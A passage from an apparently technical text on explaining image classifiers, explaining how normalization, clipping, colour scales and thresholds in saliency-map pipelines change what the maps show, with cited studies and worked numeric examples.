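The second pipeline is for affordance grounding, the task of finding the part of an object that supports an action, such as the handle of a knife for "hold". In *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Lei and colleagues (2026) ask a vision-language model which part people use. They add up its attention from each word of the answer to the image, over all layers, and choose the word with the most attention on the object. A separate segmentation model supplies the object's outline, and the program sets everything outside it to zero.

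After bilinear enlargement, the program divides the map by its maximum and raises every value to the power 0.75. This raises weak responses relative to strong ones: values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 become 1, 0.59 and 0.18. The program then applies a Gaussian blur with $\sigma$ equal to 5% of the image's shorter side and min-max scales the result. For a landscape photograph 480 pixels high, $\sigma$ is 24 pixels, and the blur turns a single sharp peak into a spot about 57 pixels wide at half its height. If an object is uniformly highlighted and has a straight edge, the blurred map has half the object's value at that edge and 16% of it 24 pixels outside, where the program had just removed all attention.

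Lee and colleagues want this spread because raw attention can collect in a few patches, and they want to highlight the whole functional part. On unfamiliar objects, their method scored 1.514 on a measure of agreement with annotated regions, against 1.368 for the best earlier method. Such agreement is relevant evidence if the goal is to find a handle, but the same map is misleading as a picture of where the model attended, because the power and the blur can join a few separate peaks into one continuous region.

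## Normalization: scaling, clipping and dropping the sign

Like most pipelines, the affordance pipeline of Lee and colleagues ends by fitting the scores to a fixed range. Some step of this kind is unavoidable, because a screen has a limited range of colours and attribution scores can have any size and either sign. The table applies four common rules to a map $A$ with five scores:

| Rule | Formula | −6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
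|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | $\frac{A-\min A}{\max A-\min A}$ | 0 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Division by the maximum | $\frac{A}{\max A}$ | −0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Clipping to between 0 and $c$ (here 2) | $\frac{\min(\max(A,0),\,c)}{c}$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute values, divided by their maximum | $\frac{\lvert A\rvert}{\max \lvert A\rvert}$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

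The limit $c$ is usually a percentile, such as the 99th, which is the value that 99% of the scores don't exceed. Depending on the rule, the score of 2 looks a fifth as strong as the score of 10, half as strong, or equally strong.

### One scale per map or one for all

Min-max scaling gives the same result for $A$ and $aA + b$, for any positive $a$ and any $b$. For example, the scores 0.5000, 0.5004 and 0.5010 have a range of 0.001, and the scores 0, 4 and 10 have a range of 10, but both maps become 0, 0.4 and 1 and look identical. Dividing by the maximum instead would show the first map as almost uniform, but it would still produce the same picture for the scores 0, 0.0004 and 0.001 as for 0, 4 and 10.

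De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, measured what this does to images where there is nothing to find. Their method produces activation maps that show where a network recognises a concept, such as "striped". For the test, they used a network trained on images with rectangular tags, and made maps for 200 images with each tag and 200 without it. They scaled each map either by its own minimum and maximum or by shared limits, which they derived from example images with and without the tag:

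| Tag and scale | Error on images with the tag | Average map value on images without it |
|---|---|---|
| C, shared limits | 0.045 | 0.003 |
| C, own minimum and maximum | 0.042 | 0.441 |
| T, shared limits | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| T, own minimum and maximum | 0.045 | 0.267 |

On images with tag C, separate scaling and scaling with shared limits did about equally well, so a benchmark that used only such images would not have revealed the problem. On images without the tag, separate scaling raised the average value about 160-fold, because it always gives some cell a value of 1. The error with shared limits depends on how they are set. When De Santis and colleagues based them on the average value of each example map, instead of a statistic that emphasises high values, the error for tag C rose from 0.045 to 0.106.

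Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, had the same problem with classifiers that detect disease and damage in barley grains. They solve it by dividing all the maps from one method by the same number. For that number, they prefer the 99th percentile of the scores in the whole set to the maximum, because a single extreme pixel could raise the maximum and dim every map. This doesn't make maps from different methods comparable, because their scores come in different units.

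*Raising the Ceiling* (2026) uses another method to display maps of where people look. It divides each density by the value it would have if gaze were spread evenly, then transforms this ratio $d$ with a fixed curve, $f(d) = 20\,(1 - e^{-d/20})$. A ratio of 1 gives about 1, a ratio of 20 gives 12.6, and the curve levels off at 20, so a nearly flat map stays pale. Applying the same method to non-negative attributions would let readers compare how concentrated two maps are, but not how strong the evidence is, because the ratio doesn't depend on the map's total.

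### When zero stops being zero

In the table of rules, min-max scaling turns a score of 0 into 0.38 only because another score is −6. Grad-CAM mostly avoids this because its ReLU removes negative scores, though bicubic enlargement can bring some back. Its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), has no ReLU step to remove them.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, studied how normalization affects a task where a network trained only on image labels must locate the object. A program scales the network's map, keeps the part above a threshold and draws a box around it. When a few cells in a map had exceptionally low scores, min-max scaling raised all the other cells so much that the box covered nearly the whole image. On a set of bird photographs, localization failed in almost every image whose lowest score was under −0.07.

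Kim and colleagues compared six methods and four kinds of scaling. Besides min-max scaling and division by the maximum, they tried a rule called PaS, which replaces the maximum in min-max scaling by the 90th percentile, and their own rule, IVR, which replaces the minimum by a percentile $P_p$:

$$A' = \frac{A - P_p(A)}{\max A - P_p(A)}$$

The table gives the localization accuracy on the birds for four of the methods, averaged over three networks. HaS hides random patches of the training images, CutMix pastes patches from one image into another, and ADL hides strongly activated regions inside the network.

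| Method | Min-max | Maximum | PaS | IVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 61.1 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 64.3 |
| ADL | 61.1 | 63.4 | 59.7 | 63.9 |
| CutMix | 60.8 | 64.1 | 59.9 | 66.8 |
| HaS | 60.6 | 65.4 | 58.1 | 67.9 |

HaS ranked fourth of the six methods with min-max scaling and first with division by the maximum. An earlier benchmark study used min-max scaling throughout and concluded that none of the newer methods clearly improved on CAM. Kim and colleagues say this conclusion holds for two other datasets but not for the bird dataset.

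None of these rules changes the order of the cells within an image, so all four would lead to the same boxes if every image had its own best threshold. The results differ because one threshold is applied to all the images, and the scaling determines which raw score it corresponds to in each. Negative scores do seem to cause the differences, because when Kim and colleagues first set the classifier's negative weights to zero, HaS scored 75.3 with min-max scaling and 74.9 with division by the maximum. All these figures measure agreement with boxes drawn around the birds, not faithfulness. IVR worked best on the birds when it discarded roughly the lower half of each map, including some positive scores.

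### The long tail

Even without negative scores, a linear scale can hide most of an attribution map. Sundararajan and colleagues computed integrated gradients for a photograph that a GoogLeNet classifier had labelled "fireboat". They set the highest-scoring pixel to the full brightness of 255 and scaled the other positive pixels in proportion. The resulting image showed the water jets on the left of the boat, but not those on the right or the structure of the boat.

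This is because the scores have a *long tail*, with a few pixels scoring very high and many low-scoring pixels together holding most of the total. A linear display showed roughly the top 500 pixels, which held 7.7% of the attribution magnitude in the fireboat example. Showing 80% of it would take about 150,000 of the million pixels in a 1024×1024 image. Sundararajan and colleagues found similar numbers for two other attribution methods across 63 images.

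Suppose a display should show the top pixels that together hold 75% of the attribution. In the fireboat example, the strongest of these pixels scored about 25 times as high as the weakest, so the weakest had a brightness of 255/25, or about 10, which looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio from 25 to 5 and raised the weakest pixel's brightness to about 50, which is visible.

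Clipping hides differences among the highest scores. If the ratio falls from 25 to 5, the clipping limit must be a fifth of the highest score, so all pixels between a fifth of the maximum and the maximum get the same colour. The linear picture suggests that the network relied on a few bright spots, which is false sparsity. The clipped picture shows more of the evidence but makes weaker scores look as strong as the strongest, and some of the faint scores it makes visible may be the gradient noise that Muzellec and colleagues traced to pooling layers. Both pictures show the same scores, and a reader who sees only one can't tell which error it contains.

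Percentile clipping also fixes in advance how much of the picture gets the strongest colour. If the limit is set at the 95th percentile of each image's pixel values, about 5% of the pixels in every image get that colour, regardless of how much evidence the model used.

Clipping can affect measurements as well as pictures. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) caps attributions at the 99.9th percentile before evaluating them, so that outliers don't dominate. One of its measures is the share of attribution mass outside the medically relevant region. Suppose a single pixel inside that region scores 100 and a hundred pixels outside it score 1 each, so that half of the mass lies outside. If a cap reduces the score of 100 to 10, the share outside rises to 91%. Limiting outliers is reasonable when they are numerical accidents, but here it would remove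 most of the attribution that the method had placed inside the region.

Clipping is sometimes a side effect of a file format. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read recoloured biomedical images, converted one set of images from 16 bits to 8 by setting every value above 255 to 255. This saturated 24% of the pixels in the median image.

### What the ophthalmologists preferred

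Sundararajan and colleagues tested these displays with five board-certified ophthalmologists, using attributions from a model that detects diabetic retinopathy. Two of the five independently assessed each image. Each doctor first graded the plain retinal photograph, then saw two displays of the same attributions side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported the evaluation. The doctors could also give reasons, for example that a display missed important features or highlighted irrelevant ones.

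The first experiment used 87 images and compared an unclipped linear map with a clipped one, which set scores below the 30th percentile to zero and capped those above the 95th. The doctors preferred the unclipped map by about 2 to 1. They more often faulted the clipped map for highlighting irrelevant features and the unclipped map for missing important ones. When a doctor chose the clipped map, it was usually because the unclipped one missed important features. For one eye with severe disease, both doctors chose the clipped map because the unclipped one omitted or barely showed the signs that mattered most for the diagnosis.

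The second experiment compared the clipped map with outlines on 51 images. To draw the outlines, a program filled small holes in the clipped map, removed stray specks and traced the borders of the regions with the most attribution. The doctors preferred outlines to the clipped map, again by about 2 to 1, although the outlines missed features more often. In 31 of the 36 comparisons that the outlines lost, the doctor gave a missed feature as a reason. Sundararajan and colleagues didn't compare outlines with the unclipped map, because the doctors' time was limited. They calculated their error bars as if every judgment were independent, but the same five people made all of them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

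They concluded that their clipping had been too aggressive and that users should be able to adjust it. That is sensible advice for a diagnostic aid, but preferring one display over another doesn't show that it is faithful to the network. The doctors judged whether the highlights matched the signs of disease they knew, so "irrelevant" meant irrelevant to the diagnosis, not to the network. For example, the clipped map for one retinal photograph showed a notch that may reveal the make of camera. A developer would need to see that notch, even though a doctor could fairly call it irrelevant. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that tuning a display to agree with the expert would encourage confirmation bias.

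Their experiment didn't measure whether the maps made the doctors more accurate. Other studies suggest that doctors' approval of a map may not mean it improves their accuracy. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, clinicians tend to rate heat maps favourably. But in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when SmoothGrad maps were added. Of the changes of mind that the explanations prompted, 31% were wrong.

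People also find it hard to read amounts from a map. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used networks that relied much more on a photograph than on the caption printed in it. Fifty people looked at heat maps and judged which had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment didn't vary the scaling, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to the display.

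### Dropping the sign

Taking absolute values gives strong evidence against a class the same colour as strong evidence for it. This can be reasonable when the question is only what influenced the output. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes absolute values because its reference masks show where a relevant signal is, but not in which direction it shifts the prediction.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend showing positive scores in green and negative ones in red. They noticed that negative pixels often lie right beside positive ones, probably because the network detects edges, and that these negative pixels only add clutter. In other images, a whole feature counts against the class, and hiding it would mislead viewers. They advise showing experts both signs first and leaving out the negative scores only if they prove redundant. With colour photographs, the sign can be lost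 even earlier, when a program combines a pixel's three colour-channel scores into one, as in Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps. Averaging the three scores, one of the options that Tětková and colleagues compare, keeps the sign.

Benchmarks normalize maps differently. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values and then min-max scales every map, so that its metrics assess the spatial distribution of relevance and not arbitrary differences in scale. But taking absolute values changes the spatial distribution, and only for some of the methods compared, since the CAM-type maps contain no negative scores. *Playing the network backward* (2026) divides absolute values by their maximum. The two rules give nearly the same result for pixel-level maps, because some pixel usually scores close to zero. But if the scores in a coarse map range from 5 to 10, min-max scaling sets the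 lowest to 0, while dividing by the maximum sets it to 0.5.

Two studies from 2026 measured how much such choices matter. Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026), in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, compared attributions for heart recordings with segments marked by experts. They added up the scores from the 12 leads of each recording and projected them onto a 3D path of the heart's electrical impulse. For these projected scores, the rank correlation with the experts was −0.07 for absolute values, 0.17 for positive scores alone and 0.22 for min-max scaled scores. The order was reversed for the original recordings, where absolute values reached 0.18, positive scores 0.08 and scaled scores 0.04. Part of that reversal may come from the choice of attribution method, because Dobiczek and colleagues picked the best method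 separately for each variant and it wasn't always the same one. For the projected scores, it was always integrated gradients. With only 20 cases, the exact values are uncertain, but the drop to −0.07 is large compared with the differences between methods that papers often report.

In the other study, whether an effect appeared depended on the normalization. Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, tested whether CLIP models, which score how well a text fits an image, reproduce a classic finding that people who hear "the boy will eat" look at the cake in a scene before it is mentioned, while "the boy will move" has no such effect. They used 18 scenes and measured the attribution on the cake minus the average on the other objects. With raw scores, the effect was significant in none of the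 four models, and three of the four estimates were in the opposite direction to the human effect. The effect was significant in all four models when negative scores were set to zero, in three when all scores were shifted so that the lowest was zero, and in two with softmax, an exponential scaling that makes the scores add up to 1.

Shankar and colleagues report all four versions and conclude that negative scores are unreliable, or at least uninformative for this task. Adding the same number to every object's score can't change the difference between the cake and the others, so the shift alone can't have produced the improvement. In their main analysis, they also scaled the scores in each scene to add up to 1. If they did the same after the shift, much of the gain may come from putting the scenes on a common scale. Scaling each map separately is then the right choice, because the task depends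 on how attribution is divided among the objects in a scene, not on the total.

### Colour scales and their limits

Once the scores lie between 0 and 1, a colour scale can still distort them. Jet is usually defined as pure blue at 0.125, cyan at 0.375, yellow at 0.625 and pure red at 0.875. A standard brightness formula, which weights green most heavily, gives these colours values of 0.07, 0.79, 0.93 and 0.21, and the dark red at the top 0.11. Jet is therefore brightest at about 63% of the maximum score, and a smooth hill of scores appears as a dark peak inside a bright ring. *Scientific colormaps and why you should care* explains that jet exaggerates small differences between cyan and yellow, hides larger ones within the blues and reds, and can create boundaries that the data don't contain. On a Grad-CAM overlay, a reader may take such a boundary for the edge of the region the network used.

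Jet's colours can also interfere with those of the photograph underneath, and unimportant regions remain visible and attract attention, as *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) notes. That paper instead blurs the low-scoring parts of the photograph. The dermatologists who advised on *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* said that rainbow-coloured maps obscured the lesion, so they had to switch back and forth between the map and the original.

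Colour scales that brighten steadily, such as viridis, avoid the false rings, but the choice among them still matters. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* compared six such scales and found that recolouring the same image changed vision-language models' answers. In a user study, *See What I Mean?* (2025) found that the colour scale significantly affected how visually impaired people interacted with heat-map explanations.

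The range of scores that the colours cover can matter just as much. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps as heat maps, contour lines or plain masks, with 30 people per type. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw one map drawn with nine settings and selected every picture that captured the object well. For heat maps, the settings were the scores at which the colours start and reach their maximum.

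The settings significantly affected which of the nine pictures people accepted, even though all nine came from identical scores. For heat maps, the lower limit mattered most. People accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine pictures when the map spilled over the object, against 2.4 when it covered too little of it. With masks and contour lines, they preferred higher cut-offs for maps that spilled over, since a higher cut-off shrinks the visible region. A designer who picks the limit by eye can therefore make a map that spreads far beyond the dog appear to fit it.

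## Thresholding: cutting a map into regions

A colour scale lets weak scores fade out gradually. A threshold removes them altogether and leaves a *mask*, which puts every pixel either inside or outside a region. Programs usually set the threshold in one of three ways:

- At a fraction of the maximum. The mask keeps every pixel that scores at least, say, 15% of the highest score, usually after min-max scaling.
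- At a percentile. The mask keeps a fixed share of the pixels, such as the top 5%.
- By an automatic method that looks for a gap in the scores. Otsu's method tries every possible cut and picks the one with the highest value of $w_0 w_1 (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2$, where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels below and above the cut, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average scores.

If ten pixels have the scores 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 9 and 10, a cut at 15% of the maximum keeps seven of them and a cut at 50% keeps two. Keeping the top 30% of pixels always leaves three, whatever their scores. Otsu's method, which maximizes the variance between the two groups, keeps only the 9 and the 10. That cut gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 7.5² = 9, while the next best, which also keeps the 4, gives 7.4.

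To turn the mask into a box, a program groups touching pixels, keeps the largest group and draws the smallest rectangle that contains it. For an outline, it traces the border of the mask. Some pipelines threshold the colours instead of the scores. *Exploring Histological Similarities Across Cancers From a Deep Learning Perspective* describes selecting the green parts of a coloured Grad-CAM map by hue, tracing their edges and drawing rectangles around them. It then uses the overlap of the rectangles to compare networks trained on different organs. The result then depends on the colour scale. On jet, for example, green marks the middle of the range, not the top.

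All three rules produce a region even from a nearly flat map, as long as the scores differ at all and, for a cut at a fraction of the maximum, the map is min-max scaled first.

### A region in the digits of π

Like ProtoPNet's crop at the 95th percentile, any cut that keeps the top 5% of a 224×224 map selects about 2,509 pixels, or two and a half cells of a 7×7 grid. It does so whether or not the map carries any information, as a grid filled with the first 49 digits of π shows:

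$$\begin{pmatrix} 3&1&4&1&5&9&2\\ 6&5&3&5&8&9&7\\ 9&3&2&3&8&4&6\\ 2&6&4&3&3&8&3\\ 2&7&9&5&0&2&8\\ 8&4&1&9&7&1&6\\ 9&3&9&9&3&7&5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Bilinear enlargement turns the digits into a smooth surface. Beyond the outermost cell centres, the program repeats the border values, as is usual. The top 5% of pixels, those above about 8.42, form five patches around the nines. The largest has roughly 1,070 pixels and joins the three nines near the bottom. The other four cover about 630 pixels in the bottom-left corner, 600 at the top right, 160 at the left edge and 45 around the lone nine in the interior.

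If the program keeps only the largest patch, it draws a box about 44 pixels wide and 52 high, at the bottom of the picture and slightly left of the middle. In a photograph of a dog, that box might fit a paw. With the same digits, a cut at 15% of the maximum removes only the areas around the 0 and the 1s, so the box covers the whole photograph.

If the random numbers had filled the pixels directly, the top 5% would have been scattered dots. The enlargement turns them into compact patches and influences their size. The patch around the 9 in the bottom-left corner is 14 times as large as the patch around the 9 in the interior, partly because the values stop falling at the border of the image and partly because an 8 lies next to the corner 9.

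### How a threshold can create progress

In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) asked whether reported progress in locating objects without annotated boxes was real. After CAM was introduced, the reported share of photographs given both the right label and a good box rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on birds and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. But researchers had chosen their thresholds differently. Many used a fixed value, usually 0.2, while others tuned the threshold, in one case by "observing a few qualitative results".

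A fixed threshold favours methods that spread their scores. On a photograph of a duck, CAM's map peaked at the face, while two later methods also gave higher scores to the body. The same threshold therefore produced larger boxes for the later methods, and those boxes overlapped better with the duck. When each method used its own best threshold, the overlaps were much more similar.

Choe and colleagues therefore measured each method at its best threshold. If $s_n$ is the map for image $n$, $B_n$ is the true box and IoU is the shared area of two boxes divided by their combined area, then

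$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAcc} = \max_\tau\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IoU}(\mathrm{box}(s_n,\tau),\,B_n) \ge 0.5\big].$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the same for all images. For OpenImages, which has exact object masks, they used the area under the curve of pixel precision against recall, which covers all thresholds. The table gives averages over three network designs:

| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
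|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best later method | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Spot in the centre of the image | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| Network trained on a few annotated images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

No later method improved on CAM by more than 0.2 points on average across the three datasets. Choe and colleagues also attribute the illusory progress to differences in training and in how much annotation researchers used for tuning, so the threshold explains only part of it.

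The third row is a fixed Gaussian spot like the one that Gupta and colleagues tried. It gets more than half of the ImageNet boxes right, again because objects tend to be in the middle. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) defines such a spot with a standard deviation of a quarter of the image's width. On a 224-pixel image, a cut at 0.5 produces a centred box 130 pixels wide, and a cut at 0.2 produces one 196 pixels wide. Choosing the best threshold therefore uses the annotations to fit the box to the typical object size. On the bird photographs, 66% of the networks that Choe and colleagues trained with random settings did worse than the spot.

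Sometimes no threshold can separate the object from the background. If water is a better sign of "duck" than a duck's feet are, a perfect map of the evidence might score the head 0.9, the water 0.6 and the feet 0.4. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Choe and colleagues prove that a threshold can recover the object only if every part of it is at least as strong a sign of the class as the background is. A map that doesn't meet this condition may still be a correct explanation, as in Draelos and Carin's example of the boats.

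### Chest X-rays with and without a cut

A measure that uses only the highest point of a map needs no threshold, so it can show whether a result depends on the choice of threshold. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) evaluated seven attribution methods with both this kind of measure and IoU, which does need a threshold. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten types of finding on X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the findings again to show how well experts agree. The study compared the maps with the reference outlines by IoU. It also counted a hit whenever a map's highest pixel, or the single point that a radiologist had chosen, fell inside the reference outline. The two measures can give different results. For example, one map had an IoU of only 0.078 and still scored a hit.

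Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 did best overall, but averaged over the ten findings it was still 26.6% worse than the radiologists by IoU and 29.4% worse by hit rate. By IoU it significantly outperformed them on two findings, and on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) it led by 56.1%. It did not significantly outperform them on any finding by hit rate, so its apparent advantage on those two depends on comparing whole regions and doesn't extend to pointing at the finding.

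Saporta and colleagues first chose thresholds with Otsu's method, then repeated the comparison with thresholds that gave the best IoU on separate validation images. The findings were similar, which they took as evidence that their evaluation was robust to the choice. This is good evidence that the average gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists depends little on how the threshold is chosen, but a single outline can still change a lot while the average stays the same.

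*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a follow-up study, found an even larger gap without any threshold. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of 520 findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Thresholding can't explain this gap, but the map's coarse grid may. After bilinear enlargement, the highest pixel normally lies beside the centre of a grid cell, so it is likely to miss a small finding between centres. The DenseNet located an enlarged heart, which is a large target, in 96.4% of cases at the hospital that supplied its training images.

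These studies measure agreement with radiologists, not faithfulness. Saporta and colleagues' network recognised support devices such as tubes with an AUROC of 0.969 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet only 35.7% of its maps hit the device. They point out that it is hard to tell whether the model or the attribution method caused the misses.

### Brain scans with a known target

*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* addresses that difficulty with prediction tasks whose signal comes from a known brain region. The researchers used about 45,000 brain scans and began with ten measurements, such as the volume of the hippocampus. These measurements usually correlate with features of the whole brain, so a network could predict hippocampal volume without using information from the hippocampus. They used regression to remove the variation each measurement shared with other regions, then trained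 networks to predict what was left.

To check that the remaining signal was local, they blanked out the target region and retrained the network. For the brightness of the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, the share of variance the network could explain fell from 0.74 to 0.00. The brain stem and the ventricles were minor exceptions. They also built two "artificial diseases", each combining measurements from two regions, and used real lesions with known outlines.

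Attribution outside the target is therefore probably, but not always, an error. The corrected measurement describes how a region differs from what would be predicted from the rest of the brain, so the network may need to use other regions for the comparison. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that a useful map should still highlight the target.

They took the absolute values of each map, smoothed them with a Gaussian with a full width at half maximum of 4 mm, divided them by their 99th percentile and removed everything below a threshold. They tried thresholds at the 0th, 80th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, and chose the 99th because it gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. Their main measure was the share of attribution mass inside the target.

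The division has no effect on this measure or on which voxels (3D pixels) a percentile cut keeps, but the cut can change the measure greatly. Suppose that 100 voxels in the target score 10 each and 10,000 voxels elsewhere score 1 each. The target holds 9% of the mass in the full map. After a cut that keeps the top 1%, or 101 voxels, it holds 99.9%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes where all the attribution lies, and the second describes only where its strongest values lie.

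The effect of a percentile threshold also depends on how much empty space the image contains. If half of a scan is background with a score of zero, the top 1% of the image covers 2% of the brain. The researchers used lower percentiles for photographs partly for this reason.

They report that choosing the best cut separately for every task and method hardly changed the scores and left the ranking of methods the same. This shows that the 99th percentile was close to the best choice for each method, but not that the ranking would be the same with no cut. A second measure, which depends less on the cut, is whether the target is among the top three brain regions when they are ranked by their strong attributions. SmoothGrad succeeded in at least 99% of cases on each of eight measurements, while Grad-CAM's success rate ranged from 0% to 84%. The threshold is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

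The study's comparison with photographs is less certain. For photographs, the ranking was reversed, with Grad-CAM ahead of SmoothGrad, and the researchers concluded that methods designed for photographs don't transfer well to brain scans. But they processed the photographs' maps differently. They dropped negative scores instead of taking absolute values, cut at the 95th percentile, and list no smoothing among the steps. The reference for the photographs was the object's outline, which is not necessarily what the network used. The reversal may come partly from these differences.

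### One cut-off for a whole dataset

Network Dissection, a method for labelling a network's internal units, instead gives each unit one cut-off for all images. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) collected each unit's activation maps over an entire dataset and chose a cut-off $T_k$ that only 0.5% of unit $k$'s values exceed. They enlarged the maps by bilinear interpolation and kept the pixels above $T_k$, so an image that doesn't activate the unit strongly has no region. They then compared the regions with human annotations of 1,197 concepts. A unit counts as a detector for the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

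The label still depends on the cut-off. When Zhou and colleagues loosened it, more units matched colours and textures instead of objects. A unit that responded to paintings and one that responded to horses both received the label "brown". With a tighter cut-off, they found fewer objects. They chose 0.5% because it reveals the specific concepts that a unit responds to most strongly.

Arithmetic explains part of the shift. If a mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and lies entirely inside a concept that covers 12.5% of them, the IoU is 0.5/12.5, or exactly 0.04. A larger concept can't pass the test, however well the unit responds to it. With a cut-off of 4% of the pixels, the loosest that Zhou and colleagues tried, the same 12.5% concept can reach 0.32. A tight cut-off therefore favours small concepts regardless of how the network behaves.

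*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the minimum IoU of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best examples reach only about 30%. Low values partly result from the tight cut-off, but an IoU of 0.04 is still weak support for calling a unit a "horse detector". Zhou and colleagues found that changing the minimum changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks.

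In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) replaced the single cut-off with several ranges. They divided each unit's activations into clusters, from weak to strong, and searched for the best description of each cluster. They confirmed that changing the threshold changes which categories of label appear, and their preliminary experiments suggested that networks also use the weaker activations in their decisions. A label based on the top 0.5% may therefore describe the strongest responses correctly but leave out much of what the unit does.

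To explain single predictions, Zhou and colleagues instead cut each unit's map at the top 0.2 of its activations in that one image, so every unit in the explanation gets a region. The label shown beside that region still comes from the earlier rule, which can return nothing.

### Thresholds fixed on separate data

One defence of thresholds is that a cut is legitimate if researchers choose it on other images and then keep it fixed. This prevents them from adjusting the cut until the mask fits the object, and it gives a fair estimate of how well the boxes will match objects in similar images. Choe and colleagues tuned the methods' other settings on separate images, but their measure uses the threshold that scores best on the test images. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) argues that this overestimates performance, since the task assumes that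 no true boxes are available, while automatic methods such as Otsu's lead to underestimates. Overfitting is probably slight with one threshold for thousands of images. The more practical problem is that a user without annotations can't find the best value.

A threshold that works on average can also fail on individual images. For one radar image in *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), a threshold at 45% of the maximum gave a satisfactory box. At 30% the box included too much background, and at thresholds above 45% it covered only part of the object. The best of three thresholds differed between images, and the paper suggests adjusting the threshold for each image.

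The main limit of the defence is that separate annotations can calibrate the size of a region to the size of objects, but they can't make the region evidence of what the network used. The spot in the centre shows this. Someone could fix its threshold on separate images too, and because it has only one setting, it would probably still get about half of the ImageNet boxes right. The procedure would be sound, but the map would contain no information about the network.

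Separate data could support a stronger claim by showing how often a region appears when there is nothing to find. A program could make maps for control images, such as De Santis and colleagues' images without the tag, and set a limit that only 5% of those maps exceed anywhere. It would have to apply the limit before any min-max scaling. A map without unusually strong scores would then produce an empty mask. Any region that appeared would be evidence of an unusually strong score there, but its outline would still only mark where the interpolated values cross the limit.

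## Randomization tests and the effect of display choices on them

Control images show what a pipeline draws when the input contains nothing to find. A *randomization test* keeps the image and replaces the model with one that has learned nothing useful. If the map stays the same, it can't have depended on what the original model learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such tests, which work on any explanation that scores parts of the input, including highlighted words.

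Both tests depend on judging how similar two maps are. Researchers usually scale the maps first and often drop the signs, and some similarity measures score smooth maps as more similar. Display choices that can mislead a reader can therefore also distort the test results.

### Replacing the weights or the labels

The weight test compares a trained network's maps with those from the same network after its weights have been replaced with random numbers. The cascading version randomizes the layers cumulatively, from the output layer towards the input, and computes a new map after each step. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. Another version randomizes each layer separately and keeps the trained weights in the others.

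The label test trains a new network on images whose labels have been shuffled. The network can only memorize these labels, because they no longer have anything to do with the images. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, until the networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. On new images, the networks did no better than guessing.

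They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- The Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels by score.
- The same correlation after taking absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares averages, contrast and patterns in small windows.
- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of a map.

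As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four measures came out within 0.002 of zero.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test because their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. The Guided Backpropagation map of a skeletal X-ray looked almost the same whether the network had been trained to estimate bone age or had entirely random weights. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit. Integrated gradients and input × gradient were harder to classify because the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores changed.

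### Borrowed detail in Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Backpropagation is an altered gradient. A program computes gradients backwards from the output, and at each ReLU unit it passes a value on only if the unit was active. Guided Backpropagation also blocks negative values:

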